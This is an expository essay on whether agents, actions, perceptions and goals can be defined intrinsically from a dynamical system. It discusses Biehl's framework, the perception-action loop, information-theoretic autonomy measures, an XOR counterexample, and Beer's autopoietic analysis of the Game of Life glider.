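# Can agency be defined within a dynamical system? Intrinsic and observer-defined accounts of action, perception and goals

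## What it means to define an agent from a system's dynamics alone

In the most general sense, an agent is a being that can act. Humans are the clearest case, many researchers would add animals and bacteria, and engineers use the word for robots and software. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry sets out the standard philosophical theory, in which an event counts as an intentional action when the agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. This theory starts with creatures that already have minds. A smaller body of work, much of it in artificial life (the study of lifelike processes in simulations and chemistry as well as in organisms), starts with only a set of states and a rule for getting from one to the next. Researchers in this area ask whether anything inside such a system is an agent, and whether the system alone determines the answer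 or an observer has to decide.

In *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl (2018) supposes that the laws of physics, with or without an element of chance, determine everything that happens. But an agent is supposed to make things happen, and it could do so only if the laws left something open. Biehl lets the laws hold everywhere and observes that some volumes of space contain humans and others do not, and that those without humans are usually far less dangerous. The problem is then to say what distinguishes the two kinds of volume, since the same laws govern both. Philosophers know a version of the conflict between laws and agency from the standard theory of action, whose critics object that a chain of mental causes turns actions into mere happenings.

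### A world with one rule

A dynamical system is a set of possible states with a rule, deterministic or random, that gives the next state from the present one. A trajectory is one complete history of the system, from its initial state onward. The Game of Life, a much-studied example, is a cellular automaton, meaning a grid of cells, each with a few possible values, that all update together by the same local rule. The mathematician John Conway invented it and described it in a letter to Martin Gardner, who introduced it to readers of Scientific American in 1970 (Horgan, 2024, *Quantum Mechanics, Free Will and "The Game of Life"*).

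In the Game of Life, each cell is ON or OFF and has eight neighbours. An ON cell stays ON if it has two or three ON neighbours; otherwise it turns OFF. An OFF cell turns ON if it has exactly three ON neighbours; otherwise it stays OFF. For example, in a horizontal bar of three ON cells on an otherwise empty grid, the middle cell has two ON neighbours and stays ON, while each end cell has only one and turns OFF. The cells directly above and below the middle cell have three each and turn ON. The bar is now vertical, and the next tick makes it horizontal again. A lone ON cell, or any pair, vanishes on the first tick, as Gardner (1970) observed in *The Game of Life, Part I*.

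Other patterns seem to travel. The best known is the glider, which appears to move although every cell stays where it is, as *The Existence of Software* points out. Horgan asks whether our own actions are as predetermined as those of Life's creatures, and gives up on answering. But calling them "creatures" already goes beyond Life's rule, which has no term for a glider or for anything a glider does.

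A multivariate Markov chain is a system of the same general kind with room for chance. It has several variables, time runs in steps, and the next joint state depends, possibly at random, only on the present one. Write $x_{i,t}$ for the value of variable $i$ at time $t$, and $x_t$ for all the values at that time. In the simplest form the rule is

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)=\prod_i p_i(x_{i,t+1}\mid x_t),$$

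so that each variable has its own probabilities for its next value, given the present state of the whole. Life is the special case in which every one of these probabilities is 0 or 1. On a 4-by-4 grid it has $2^{16}$, or 65,536, possible states.

Biehl works with finite chains of this sort because they include cellular automata, where the same law holds at every point, and can approximate moving particles or reacting and diffusing chemicals. Anything that runs on a computer is finite anyway. Using these chains also does not require assuming energy or work. If agents turn out to need something like energy, Biehl would rather discover that than assume it.

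### What an agent has to have

In *Defining Agency*, Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009) collected many definitions of agency and found that most rely on terms that need explaining as much as "agent" does. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's artificial intelligence textbook, for example, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, but this doesn't specify who does the viewing or what makes a part a sensor. Barandiaran and colleagues extracted three conditions from what the definitions have in common.

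They call the first condition individuality, meaning that the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. An observer can draw a boundary around anything. A table, pen, lamp and computer make up a "workplace" because somebody finds the grouping useful, and no process in the office holds them together. The argument is that if an agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, then that observer, being an agent, would need another observer, and so on without end. This regress is a good reason to think that some agents have boundaries that no observer drew. It doesn't show that all agents do, because someone who takes human observers for granted can still treat a robot as an agent whose boundary an observer drew.

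Interactional asymmetry is the demand that the agent be a source of activity and not merely undergo it. This proved hard to pin down. Barandiaran and colleagues considered tracing an action to whoever supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work. They considered statistical measures of influence, but a person diving off a cliff and a person falling off it are, except for a split second, in nearly the same physical situation. They settled on something weaker than causation:

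$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E),\qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E),\qquad \Delta p=H_T(S),\quad p\in Q.$$

Here $S$ is the state of the agent and $E$ is the state of the environment, and each affects the other. $Q$ is the set of conditions under which they interact, $p$ is the conditions in that set that the agent can alter, and $T$ is the period over which it alters them. The diver's muscles change $p$, and gravity then drives the motion.

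The diver makes the idea intuitive, but the equations are of limited help to someone who has only a Markov chain. They come with $S$ and $E$ already separated. They also place $p$ outside the two states, whereas in a chain with a fixed rule anything that changes is part of the state, so the agent has no separate parameter to adjust. Barandiaran and colleagues call this part of their account incomplete.

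The remaining condition is normativity. A person with Parkinson's disease is an individual and the source of her tremors, yet nobody counts the tremors as her actions, because they answer to no goal or norm of hers. A norm is something a system can fail to meet. Planets cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Barandiaran and colleagues insist that the norm come from the system itself, and they look for it in what the system needs in order to keep going. They tried the three conditions on five cases:

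| Case | Individual? | Source of the interaction? | Meets a norm of its own? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the osmosis benefits it | No |
| Human with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten warmed by its mother | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards nutrients | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

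The verdicts rest on ordinary judgement about what counts as acting, and Barandiaran and colleagues accept that evidence may force a revision. In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) keeps the same three conditions and says that, in the move from physics to agents, actions replace events, norms replace laws, and goals replace equilibria. A formal account has to show how to get from the physical terms to the terms for agents.

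Biehl uses a leaner working definition, in which an agent is a distinguished entity that perceives, acts and is directed towards goals, and that lies inside a system strictly larger than itself. "Strictly larger" means that something else exists at every moment of the agent's existence. Since agents are a subset of the entities in a system, defining agents requires a definition of entities broad enough to include every agent. The goals can be of any kind, including ones that don't benefit the agent.

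### The requirement, and why anyone would want it

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, broadly agree with these conditions but want formal definitions of them. They allow only the intrinsic properties of the dynamical system to represent an agent, and they require action, perception and goal-directedness to be defined in terms of that system before anyone appeals to them.

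Suppose a programmer colours one cell of a Game of Life grid red and calls it a sensor. The rule does not depend on the colour, so removing it changes no trajectory. If agents must be defined from the dynamics alone, the cell can be a sensor only if it meets some criterion written in terms of cells, values, times and probabilities. This standard poses a problem for much existing work, including models that start by labelling one process "agent" and another "environment".

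The least ambitious motive is self-discipline. Biehl worries about producing an account of agents that only seems compatible with physical law, and a fully formal setting makes it harder to fill a gap in the account with an unstated assumption.

Artificial life studies "life-as-it-could-be", in Christopher Langton's phrase, and Biehl and colleagues want to study agents in the same spirit. A criterion that mentions only variables and probabilities applies to any system of the right mathematical type, including a cellular automaton, where a criterion that mentions nerves or limbs would be useless. Biehl imagines two ways to test such a criterion. Given formal models of beakers full of chemicals, it would predict which starting conditions and outside influences lead to a bacterium. Failing that, it might predict which simulations contain agents that researchers find convincing. He expects neither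 soon. Both tests require somebody to recognise the agent, so observers have a role in judging the definition even if the definition doesn't refer to them.

Biehl and colleagues also hope to take a step towards defining life as a natural kind, a category fixed by nature rather than by human convention. They take the idea from Cleland and Chyba's *Defining 'Life'* (2002). We can define a conventional category such as "bachelor" by inspecting our own concept, but this doesn't work for a natural kind such as water. Before molecular theory, people could only list water's properties (wet, odourless, thirst-quenching) and argue over which were essential. Afterwards they could say that water is H2O. Cleland and Chyba think that attempts to define life are still at the earlier stage.

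This is a weaker endorsement than it may seem. Cleland and Chyba allow that life may not be a natural kind, in which case its definition will always be a matter of linguistic choice. The formula for water also came out of a theory, and in a later chapter, *Does life have a definition*, they say outright that "What is life?" calls for a general theory of living systems and not for a definition. A formula for agents written before such a theory exists could easily be another list of properties, expressed in symbols. Biehl in effect responds by calling his definitions tentative and making prediction their eventual test. It seems right to treat them as conjectures.

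Some philosophers would expect the search to fail whatever formula is used. Eliminativists hold that talk of agents is a convenient shorthand for physical processes and marks no real division among them. Barandiaran replies that they must still explain why the shorthand is convenient in some cases and not in others. That is a fair demand, but a feature of the dynamics that explained this might come in degrees, and might matter only to describers with certain interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on action describes a view, inspired by Kant, that one has to study agency from the agent's own perspective, and a separate view that no account can analyze action into simpler components. If either view is right, no criterion stated in terms of cells and probabilities will define action. Biehl and colleagues concede that success is not guaranteed, and hope that a failure would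 at least show what went wrong.

### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

"Intrinsic" has several meanings in these debates, and it is easy to show that an account is intrinsic in one sense and conclude that it is intrinsic in another. Biehl and colleagues use the word for a definition stated wholly in terms of the system's states and dynamics. In *Autopoiesis, adaptivity, teleology, agency*, Di Paolo (2005) writes of "intrinsic teleology", meaning that a goal belongs to the system itself, as staying alive belongs to an organism, and was not put there by a designer. One might also call an account intrinsic because it is free of arbitrary choices, so that any two people who applied it would find the same agents.

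Biehl illustrates a point about symmetry with a toy system, a chain that behaves like a thermostat. A controller variable is 1 when at most half of a group of binary variables are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each variable in the group then copies the controller with a fixed probability and otherwise keeps its value. As a result, the number of 1s in the group hovers around half.

If we define a goal as a level to which some quantity tends to return, "half of them at 1" qualifies, and the definition uses only the dynamics. Yet it is hardly the chain's own goal in Di Paolo's sense, since whoever wrote the rule set the threshold and no variable ceases to exist if the count drifts to zero. The account also depends on choices. Somebody decided to count the 1s, and nothing so far determines whether the thermostat is the controller alone or the controller together with its group. Conversely, a bacterium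 may have needs of its own even though biologists identify it by eye.

Biehl's framework aims to define agents from a system's dynamics, but it still requires choices. One is how to arrive at the entity-set, the patterns that some stated criterion picks out as the things that exist in a system. Biehl calls this a matter of choice, although he does propose a criterion. Biehl and colleagues also take the variables as given, along with a "space-like" and a "time-like" structure that they say they cannot yet do without. To assign probabilities to trajectories, they need a distribution over initial states, which the system's rule does not supply; in their experiments they make every initial state equally likely. These choices are milder than drawing a boundary by hand around each candidate agent, because researchers make them once, state them openly, and must then accept whatever agents result.

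### Four questions for any proposal

A proposal for finding agents in a dynamical system can define some aspects of agency intrinsically but not others, so it helps to consider each aspect separately.

1. Who picks the variables? A cellular automaton comes with its cells. A pond does not come with a list of variables: one modeller may track the position of every particle, another the concentration of each chemical at every point, and a thing that is easy to follow in one description may be hard to find in the other.

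2. Who picks the entity? Either a criterion stated in terms of the dynamics singles out certain patterns, or somebody points at the screen and says "that one".

3. What makes an event an action? It cannot be that the agent caused the event and the rule did not, because the rule covers every event in the system. The answer has to mark a difference between events that are equally lawful, as the dive and the fall are.

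4. Where does the goal come from? A designer may have built it in, an observer may have read it into the behaviour, or it may follow from what the system needs in order to persist. Biehl's thesis offers formal definitions of entities, actions and perceptions, and makes no proposal about goals.

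## The perception-action loop, in which the agent is assumed from the start

In most formal work on agents, researchers assume the agent rather than search a system for it. They take two interacting processes, call one the agent and the other its environment, and study how each influences the other. This model is called the perception-action loop. Biehl traces the idea to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll in 1920. Randall Beer gave it a modern form using dynamical systems in 1995, and Alexander Klyubin and colleagues expressed it as a network of random variables in 2004.

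In its simplest version the loop is a multivariate Markov chain with only two variables. $M_t$ is the state of the agent at time $t$, which researchers usually call its memory although it covers the agent's whole internal state. $E_t$ is the state of everything else. Each depends on both of the previous values:

$$p(m_{t+1},e_{t+1}\mid m_t,e_t)=p(m_{t+1}\mid m_t,e_t)\;p(e_{t+1}\mid m_t,e_t).$$

### Reading sensors and actions off the dynamics

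Nothing in this chain is a sensor or an action yet. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, obtain both from the transition probabilities. They put two environment states $\hat e$ and $\bar e$ in the same group if the two have the same effect on the agent's next state, whatever its present state is:

$$\hat e\equiv\bar e\iff p(m_{t+1}\mid m_t,\hat e)=p(m_{t+1}\mid m_t,\bar e)\quad\text{for all } m_t,\,m_{t+1}.$$

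The resulting division of the environment's states into groups is the sensor partition, and each group is one sensor value.

For example, suppose a heater switches on when the room is below 18 degrees, switches off when it is above 22, and otherwise stays as it is. Let $M$ be the heater's setting and $E$ the temperature. The heater has three sensor values: below 18, from 18 to 22, and above 22. Five and 17 degrees are the same sensor value because both always lead to the heater being on. Two temperatures must have the same effect whatever the heater's present state is to count as the same sensor value. A heater that is off stays off at both 21 and 25 degrees, but these are different sensor values because a heater that is on stays on at 21 and switches off at 25.

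Actions are defined in the same way, with the roles of memory and environment reversed. Two memory states belong to the same action if they have the same effect on the environment's next state, whatever state the environment is in. Suppose the heater also counts how often it has switched. The count does not affect the room, so all the memory states in which the heater is on form a single action.

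We can add the sensor value $S_t$ and the action $A_t$ to the chain as intermediate variables, so that $M_{t+1}$ depends on $M_t$ and $S_t$ while $E_{t+1}$ depends on $E_t$ and $A_t$. This leaves the probability of every joint history of $M$ and $E$ unchanged, a result Biehl and Polani call the invariant extension theorem. Because $S_t$ is a function of $E_t$, only one term in the sum over possible sensor values is nonzero at each step. All environment states with that sensor value give the same probabilities for $m_{t+1}$, so the remaining term equals the original one. The same argument applies to actions. The sensor values therefore capture the environment's entire influence on the agent, and adding them introduces no new dynamics.

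This definition of perception and action is intrinsic, provided that somebody has already supplied $M$ and $E$, but it is very permissive. If we swap the two labels, the room becomes an agent that perceives whether the heater is on and has three ways of acting on it. In *Causal blankets*, Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020) proved a more general result that also covers processes whose next state depends on their distant past. However we divide such a process in two, there is a pair of sensory and active variables between the halves, and it is unique up to relabelling. Finding a perception-action loop in a system is therefore no evidence that the system contains an agent.

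Rosas and colleagues also rank divisions by how well they fit the loop. The fit is worse the more the next states of the two parts are correlated in a way that their joint past doesn't explain. This measure can't distinguish between divisions of a deterministic system such as the Game of Life. The past fixes both next states completely, so no correlation is left to explain and every division of the grid in two fits the loop perfectly.

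### How much of its own future an agent determines

If the loop is too easy to find, we might also require that the environment not fully control the agent. This requirement is usually expressed using entropy, $H$, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy $H(M_{t+1}\mid E_t)$ is the average uncertainty about the agent's next state, $M_{t+1}$, given the environment's present state, $E_t$. When it is above zero, the environment's present state does not fully determine the agent's next state, and the agent is called non-heteronomous.

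The heater passes this test. At 20 degrees, it may be on or off at the next step, depending on whether it was already on. A simpler heater with a single threshold at 20 degrees fails because the temperature alone determines its next setting.

However, pure noise also passes. If $M$ is a fresh coin toss at every step, the environment tells us nothing about it, but nobody would call the coin self-governing. Bertschinger, Olbrich and colleagues (2008), in *Autonomy*, propose a measure that removes the noise. They take the mutual information between the agent's successive states, meaning the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other, and they condition it on the history of the environment, $E_{\le t}$:

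$$I(M_{t+1};M_t\mid E_{\le t})=H(M_{t+1}\mid E_{\le t})-H(M_{t+1}\mid M_t,E_{\le t}).$$

The first term on the right is non-heteronomy, now relative to the whole history. The second is the uncertainty that remains once we also know the agent's own state. For the coin, both terms are 1 bit, so its autonomy is zero.

Someone with a full record of the temperature can look up the last time it left the band between 18 and 22 degrees and infer how the heater is set now. So the heater is non-heteronomous relative to the present temperature but has no autonomy relative to a long enough record.

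Bertschinger and colleagues recommend this measure for systems that cannot influence their environment. For other systems it can be misleading. If a robot writes its plan on a whiteboard and then follows it, anyone who has read the whiteboard can predict the robot, so the robot scores zero even though the plan was its own. For a system with full control over its environment, they would leave the environment out and use $I(M_{t+1};M_t)$. Most interesting cases involve partial control, where correlations alone don't show whether the agent or the environment was responsible. A researcher who knows the interaction structure can use a causal version of the measure, but this also doesn't deal well with synergy, in which the agent and the environment jointly determine an outcome that neither determines alone.

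They tried the measure on simple automata, an agent moving in space, gliders, and an early computer model of a self-producing cell. The work also led them to question the "seemingly innocent" distinction between system and environment they had started from. Work on such measures continues in *Proto-Cognitive Bases of Agency* (2025), which describes a toy experiment that measures under-determination and self-determination in the Game of Life.

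Empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005, is about an agent's potential influence on its surroundings. In its one-step form it is

$$\max_{p(a_t)} I(A_t;S_{t+1}),$$

the largest amount of information that the agent's choice of action could convey to its own next sensor value. An agent whose four actions reliably lead to four different readings has 2 bits of empowerment. If it is stuck in a hole where every action leads to the same reading, it has none.

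A controller that seeks states of high empowerment can balance a pole without any description of the task, so empowerment can stand in for a goal. This is the closest the loop comes to explaining where goals come from, but it falls well short because a designer still has to make the controller seek those states. Empowerment is also a maximum over all probability distributions of the action, which treats the action as a free input. In a closed chain, however, the memory state fixes the action. Empowerment therefore measures what an agent could do if something could set its actions at will, and the chain itself may never produce the actions that achieve the maximum.

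### The circle

Non-heteronomy, autonomy and empowerment all require us to know which process is $M$. The obvious definition of "agent" is circular, so we can't use it to identify $M$.

Biehl and Polani start from a common philosophical view that actions are things an individual makes happen, rather than things that merely happen to it. A stone that rolls downhill and breaks a window also makes something happen, but we don't call that an action because the stone isn't an agent. An action is therefore an event that an agent makes happen, but an agent is usually defined as a thing that performs actions, so each definition depends on the other.

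Suppose everybody agrees that a cat knocked over a cup and a stone broke a window. If we call only the cat an agent, then knocking over the cup is an action and breaking the window isn't, so the cat performs actions and the stone doesn't, as the two definitions require. The definitions hold equally well if we call only the stone an agent, or both, or neither, so they give no reason to prefer any of these answers.

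The phrase "makes happen" can't decide between the alternatives in a Markov chain, because the transition rule already covers every event. Causal models alone don't remove the difficulty, since causal definitions of agents can be similarly circular.

The perception-action loop avoids circularity by assuming from the start that $M$ is the agent. An action is then a group of $M$'s states that have the same effect on $E$. This definition uses "agent" only as a name for $M$, so we can apply it without knowing what an agent is.

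Assuming an agent in a model is a different defect from defining agency circularly. A circular definition settles nothing even when all the facts are known, whereas an assumption settles a great deal, and we can state it, vary it and ask whether it is true. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) explicitly assume two coupled systems, "the system" and "the environment", with a fixed division between them. They suggest that later work might let the division change in order to study systems that grow.

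Assuming an agent from the start does no harm for many purposes. A roboticist already knows which part of the system is the robot, and Biehl grants that the loop's success justifies the choice for researchers studying other aspects of agents. But the assumption can be false. Biehl cites Orseau and Ring's 2012 argument that, in a realistic setting, the environment can overwrite an artificial agent's memory, so there is really only one memory, with the agent's data somewhere inside it. A model that assumes an agent also cannot be used to determine whether a system contains one.

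### Searching instead of assuming

A defender of the loop can reply that naming $M$ beforehand only nominates a candidate. Someone has to pick the number 91 before checking whether it is prime, but that doesn't make primality circular or a matter of opinion. The defender can then propose testing every possible division of the system and keeping those that pass. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014), in *The Information Theory of Individuality*, propose a procedure of this kind for finding biological individuals. They pick arbitrary divisions and retain the ones that meet strict criteria.

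The reply is good and removes the circularity. It may also remove the assumption of an agent, depending on the test and on what counts as "every possible division".

The test must be one that some candidates fail. Rosas and colleagues showed that checking only for the presence of a loop does not meet this requirement. Krakauer and colleagues prove that their autonomy scores never fall as the system takes in more variables, so the whole world always gets the top score or ties for it. They therefore enlarge a candidate only as long as this improves prediction of its own future, and they also check how much new information still flows in from outside.

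The choice of divisions causes a deeper problem, which a small constructed example brings out. Let $M$ and $E$ be independent bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. Write $\oplus$ for XOR, the operation that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. A prime marks the value at the next step, and the rule is

$$M'=M\oplus E,\qquad E'=M.$$

No two joint states lead to the same successor, so the bits remain independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every later step.

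$M$, taken as the candidate agent, passes the one-step test for non-heteronomy. $M'$ equals $M$ when $E$ is 0 and the opposite of $M$ when $E$ is 1, so someone who knows only $E$ cannot predict $M'$ better than chance. $H(M'\mid E)$ is therefore 1 bit, the highest value possible for a single bit.

We can also describe the rest of the system by a different bit, $U=M\oplus E$. This loses no information, because $E$ can be recovered as $M\oplus U$. The rule for $M$ is now $M'=U$, so $U$ determines $M'$, which means $H(M'\mid U)=0$ and $M$ fails the test. $M$ still takes the same values at the same times, and only the description of its surroundings has changed.

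A search that allows all three bits has six cases to consider:

| Candidate agent | Rest of the system | Candidate's next value | Uncertainty given the rest | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $M$ | $E$ | $M\oplus E$ | 1 bit | Yes |
| $M$ | $U$ | $U$ | 0 bits | No |
| $U$ | $M$ | $U\oplus M$ | 1 bit | Yes |
| $U$ | $E$ | $E$ | 0 bits | No |
| $E$ | $U$ | $E\oplus U$ | 1 bit | Yes |
| $E$ | $M$ | $M$ | 0 bits | No |

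Each bit is an agent under one description and is controlled by something else under another. The search returns three competing answers, and they can't be ranked by how well they fit the perception-action loop, because the system is deterministic and all three fit perfectly.

The transition probabilities give no reason to regard $E$ as the real bit and $U$ as the artificial one. We computed $U$ partly from $M$, but someone who began with $M$ and $U$ would compute $E$ partly from $M$ too, as $M\oplus U$. $M$ and $U$ are also just as independent of each other as $M$ and $E$ are. And if we take $U$ as the agent and $M$ as its environment, the rule is $U'=U\oplus M$ and $M'=U$, which is the original rule with new letters. Location in space might give a reason to prefer $E$. If $M$ and $E$ are the contents of two neighbouring cells, then $U$ is not the content of any cell. That seems to me a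 perfectly reasonable ground, but the rule for the two bits doesn't include where they are.

A better objection is that the test looks back only one step, whereas Bertschinger and colleagues condition on the environment's history. In this example, $E$ keeps a copy of $M$'s previous value, like the robot's whiteboard, and a little algebra shows that $M_{t+1}=E_{t-1}$. Someone who remembers $E$ from one step earlier can therefore predict $M$ exactly, so $M$ fails under both descriptions. The two descriptions now agree, but no candidate for an agent remains.

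It comes back if we keep $M'=M\oplus E$ but let $E$ be a fresh coin toss at every step. A complete record of the tosses still leaves $M'$ uncertain by 1 bit, because the record doesn't include $M$'s initial value. Since $M$ and $E$ together determine $M'$, the full measure of autonomy is also 1 bit. If we use $U$ in place of $E$, we again have $M'=U$, and the autonomy of $M$ is zero.

Bertschinger and colleagues could answer that they warned against using the measure where there is synergy, and XOR is the standard example of synergy. But $M'=U$ involves no synergy, because $U$ alone determines $M'$. Whether the warning applies therefore also depends on the description. Their other measure, $I(M_{t+1};M_t)$, makes no reference to the environment, so it is the same under both descriptions. It is zero in this example because $M$ alone gives no information about $M\oplus E$.

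So searching works well once the variables are fixed. If $M$ and $E$ are the only bits allowed, the one-step test accepts $M$ and rejects $E$ without any decision by an observer. Instead of choosing the agent, an observer now has to choose the variables. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't explained how to identify the best variables or the right time scale. They expect the search itself to support good choices, but in the XOR example it supports three choices equally.

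A cellular automaton is a more favourable case because its cells are given in advance. But Biehl objects that even there, a search over sets of variables assigns the agent the same cells in every history of the system, whereas a glider may cross different cells in another history or never appear.

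## The glider in the Game of Life

No fixed set of cells can represent a glider, but Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist at Indiana University, has defined a boundary and an environment for it. His *Characterizing autopoiesis in the Game of Life* (2015) identifies what a glider consists of, and *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014) shows how every possible arrangement of the cells next to it affects it. Both studies are based on autopoiesis, a concept the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced in the 1970s.

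### Autopoiesis and the observer

Autopoiesis means self-production. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces the components whose interactions sustain the network, and that builds and maintains its own boundary. In a living cell, the standard example, reactions make the molecules that carry out those reactions, and some of these molecules form the membrane that keeps the rest together. Beer, in *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis*, stresses how abstract this definition is. It requires neither a particular chemistry nor reproduction, so one can look for autopoiesis in a cellular automaton.

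Maturana and Varela distinguish a system's organisation, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its structure, the components and relations that realise it at a given moment. A cell's structure changes constantly, but it remains a cell as long as its organisation survives. If it loses that organisation, it disintegrates.

Maturana and Varela also insist that a community of observers, using language, distinguishes each unit from its background, and that no unit is given in advance. They explain the observer within their theory, which avoids the endless regress of observers that Barandiaran and colleagues warned of. Living systems are autopoietic, some of them come to interact through language, and those can draw distinctions. Beer describes this as taking out an enormous explanatory loan and then repaying it. The theory explains how there could be observers, but not which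 distinctions they should draw, and someone looking for agents in a Markov chain wants to know the latter.

### The cycle and its boundary

Beer begins with a description that anyone watching the screen could give. A glider is a non-empty 3-by-3 pattern that recurs after four ticks, shifted by one cell horizontally and one vertically:

```
tick 0     tick 1     tick 2     tick 3     tick 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
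. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At each tick two ON cells turn OFF and two OFF cells turn ON. After eight ticks the glider has moved two cells diagonally, and all five cells that were ON at the start are OFF. Beer checked all 512 possible 3-by-3 patterns and found sixteen that fit the description. They come in two shapes, the wedge (ticks 0, 2 and 4 above) and the rocket (ticks 1 and 3), each with four orientations and two mirror images.

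This identifies gliders but doesn't explain what holds one together. To explain that, Beer treats each application of Life's rule to a cell as a process, which may turn the cell ON, turn it OFF, keep it ON or keep it OFF. Each process helps to set up others. For example, the OFF cell below the middle of the wedge's row of three has three ON neighbours, so it turns ON, and it then helps to determine what its own neighbours do at the next tick. These dependencies link processes and components into a network, which recurs after four ticks one cell further along the diagonal. According to Biehl, this recurrence is Beer's criterion of organisational closure, and Beer finds a pattern's boundary by working out what the recurrence requires.

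The five ON cells usually called the "glider" can renew the pattern only if the cells around them are OFF. If the cell below the left end of the row of three were also ON, for example, the cell below the middle would have four ON neighbours and stay OFF, and the rocket would not form. Beer therefore counts every OFF cell that touches an ON cell as part of the glider. These seventeen OFF cells bring the total to twenty-two and form a boundary between the ON cells and everything else. The glider also depends on cells outside this boundary, because they are neighbours of the outer OFF cells, but they can vary to some extent without destroying it.

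*Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) gives a full version of the network that allows for other things near the glider. It has 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes involve cells that the glider leaves behind, and these processes do not contribute to its renewal.

Much simpler patterns also achieve closure. A block, a 2-by-2 square of ON cells, renews itself at every tick because each of its cells has three ON neighbours. In 1993 Barry McMullin asked readers of The Observer, a newsletter on autopoietic theory, whether such patterns were autopoietic. Conor Doherty compared the block to a rock, replying that it was organisationally closed but had no equivalent of metabolism.

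### Sorting the surroundings

Twenty-four cells immediately surround a glider, so they have $2^{24}$, or 16,777,216, possible arrangements. Beer tried every one on a wedge and on a rocket, with all the cells further out OFF, and looked at the next tick. For 16,683,428 of the arrangements, neither shape survives. The wedge survives 72,440 and the rocket 22,496, including 1,148 that both survive. Beer grouped these according to the glider that results and obtained six classes, which he labelled with colours:

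| Class | Change of shape | Direction of travel | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Wedge to rocket | Same | 8,320 |
| Brown | Wedge to rocket | Reversed | 8,192 |
| Blue | Wedge to wedge | Same | 21,112 |
| Orange | Wedge to rocket | Reversed | 34,816 |
| Gray | Rocket to wedge | Same | 15,456 |
| Green | Rocket to rocket | Turned by a right angle | 7,040 |

Black and gray mark the ordinary cycle, which continues as if nothing were there. Brown and orange mark cases that differ from each other in the orientation and handedness of the resulting rocket.

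Maturana and Varela use the term "cognitive domain" for the interactions that a system can undergo without losing its identity, and this table summarises the glider's. Two arrangements in the same class leave the glider in the same state, so it is impossible to tell from the glider alone which one it met. The sensor partition in the perception-action loop also groups environment states by their effect on the agent, but there the agent always has a next state, whereas the glider may not. Biehl and Polani later generalised Beer's sorting to other patterns and to systems that involve chance.

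One can derive each class by hand from Life's rule. The brown class, for example, contains the arrangements that reverse a wedge. The OFF cell above the left end of the row of three normally turns ON, because it has three ON neighbours. For a brown transition it must stay OFF, so its one neighbour outside the glider must be ON, which brings the count to four. Conditions of this kind fix seven of the twenty-four surrounding cells, leave eleven free and allow four patterns for the remaining six, giving $2^{11}\times 4=8{,}192$ arrangements. Beer acknowledges that the classes look like nonsense to a human observer, and they correspond to nothing like food or predators. Beer and his co-authors later obtained the same six classes from the process network, without testing any arrangements.

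The counts assume that somebody sets the surroundings by hand. Otherwise, the surroundings follow Life's rule too, and the glider disturbs them. Of the 72,440 arrangements that a wedge survives for one tick, it survives 4,458 for two ticks, 2,362 for five and 2,241 for more than ten. In *Bittorio revisited*, Beer (2019) analysed both sides of this interaction in Life universes small enough to treat completely, and derived every possible "life" of a glider there. Few of the many Life patterns tested in *Resilient Life* (2020) proved resilient, so the glider isn't unusually fragile.

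### What the rule fixes and what Beer chose

Anyone who starts with the same sixteen configurations and keeps the more distant cells OFF will get the same counts. Survival is rarer if those cells can vary too. Averaged over the two shapes, a glider survives about 0.28 per cent of the arrangements that Beer tried in 2014. For two surrounding rings of cells, figures from Beer and colleagues give a share of about 0.13 per cent. *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology* (2026) uses their derivation as a toy model for the survival limits of real cells.

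Gliders also form without anyone placing them. A 100-by-100 grid filled at random starts with only about one glider, even at the density most favourable to them, and according to Beer the surroundings destroy nearly all such gliders at once. But new ones keep forming, and their number peaks at around tick 60.

However, Beer chose to study gliders and wrote his description to fit a pattern that Life enthusiasts had known for decades. The analyst may not need to do this. Biehl suggests searching all the patterns in a trajectory for closure and then reconstructing their boundaries, although he notes that Beer does not say whether this is possible in principle.

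A search would still need a rule for deciding whether a glider survives an interruption. Beer counts a glider as destroyed if anything breaks its organisation, even if an identical glider forms immediately afterwards. Biehl reports that Beer considered two alternatives. In the first, a pattern survives as long as it has the potential for closure, but repeated disturbances could then change its organisation so much that it would be hard to say what defined it. In the second, any closure is enough, so a blinker, the flipping bar of three cells, could become a glider and remain the same individual. Beer and colleagues concede that their survival limits are "still partially observer dependent" for this reason.

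Life enthusiasts have built devices to redirect gliders. In every case that Beer examined, the original glider disintegrated and one with the desired heading appeared several ticks later. Someone watching the screen would naturally describe a single glider changing course, but by Beer's criterion there were two gliders with a gap between them. The two descriptions agree about every cell at every tick, so the dynamics cannot show that either is wrong.

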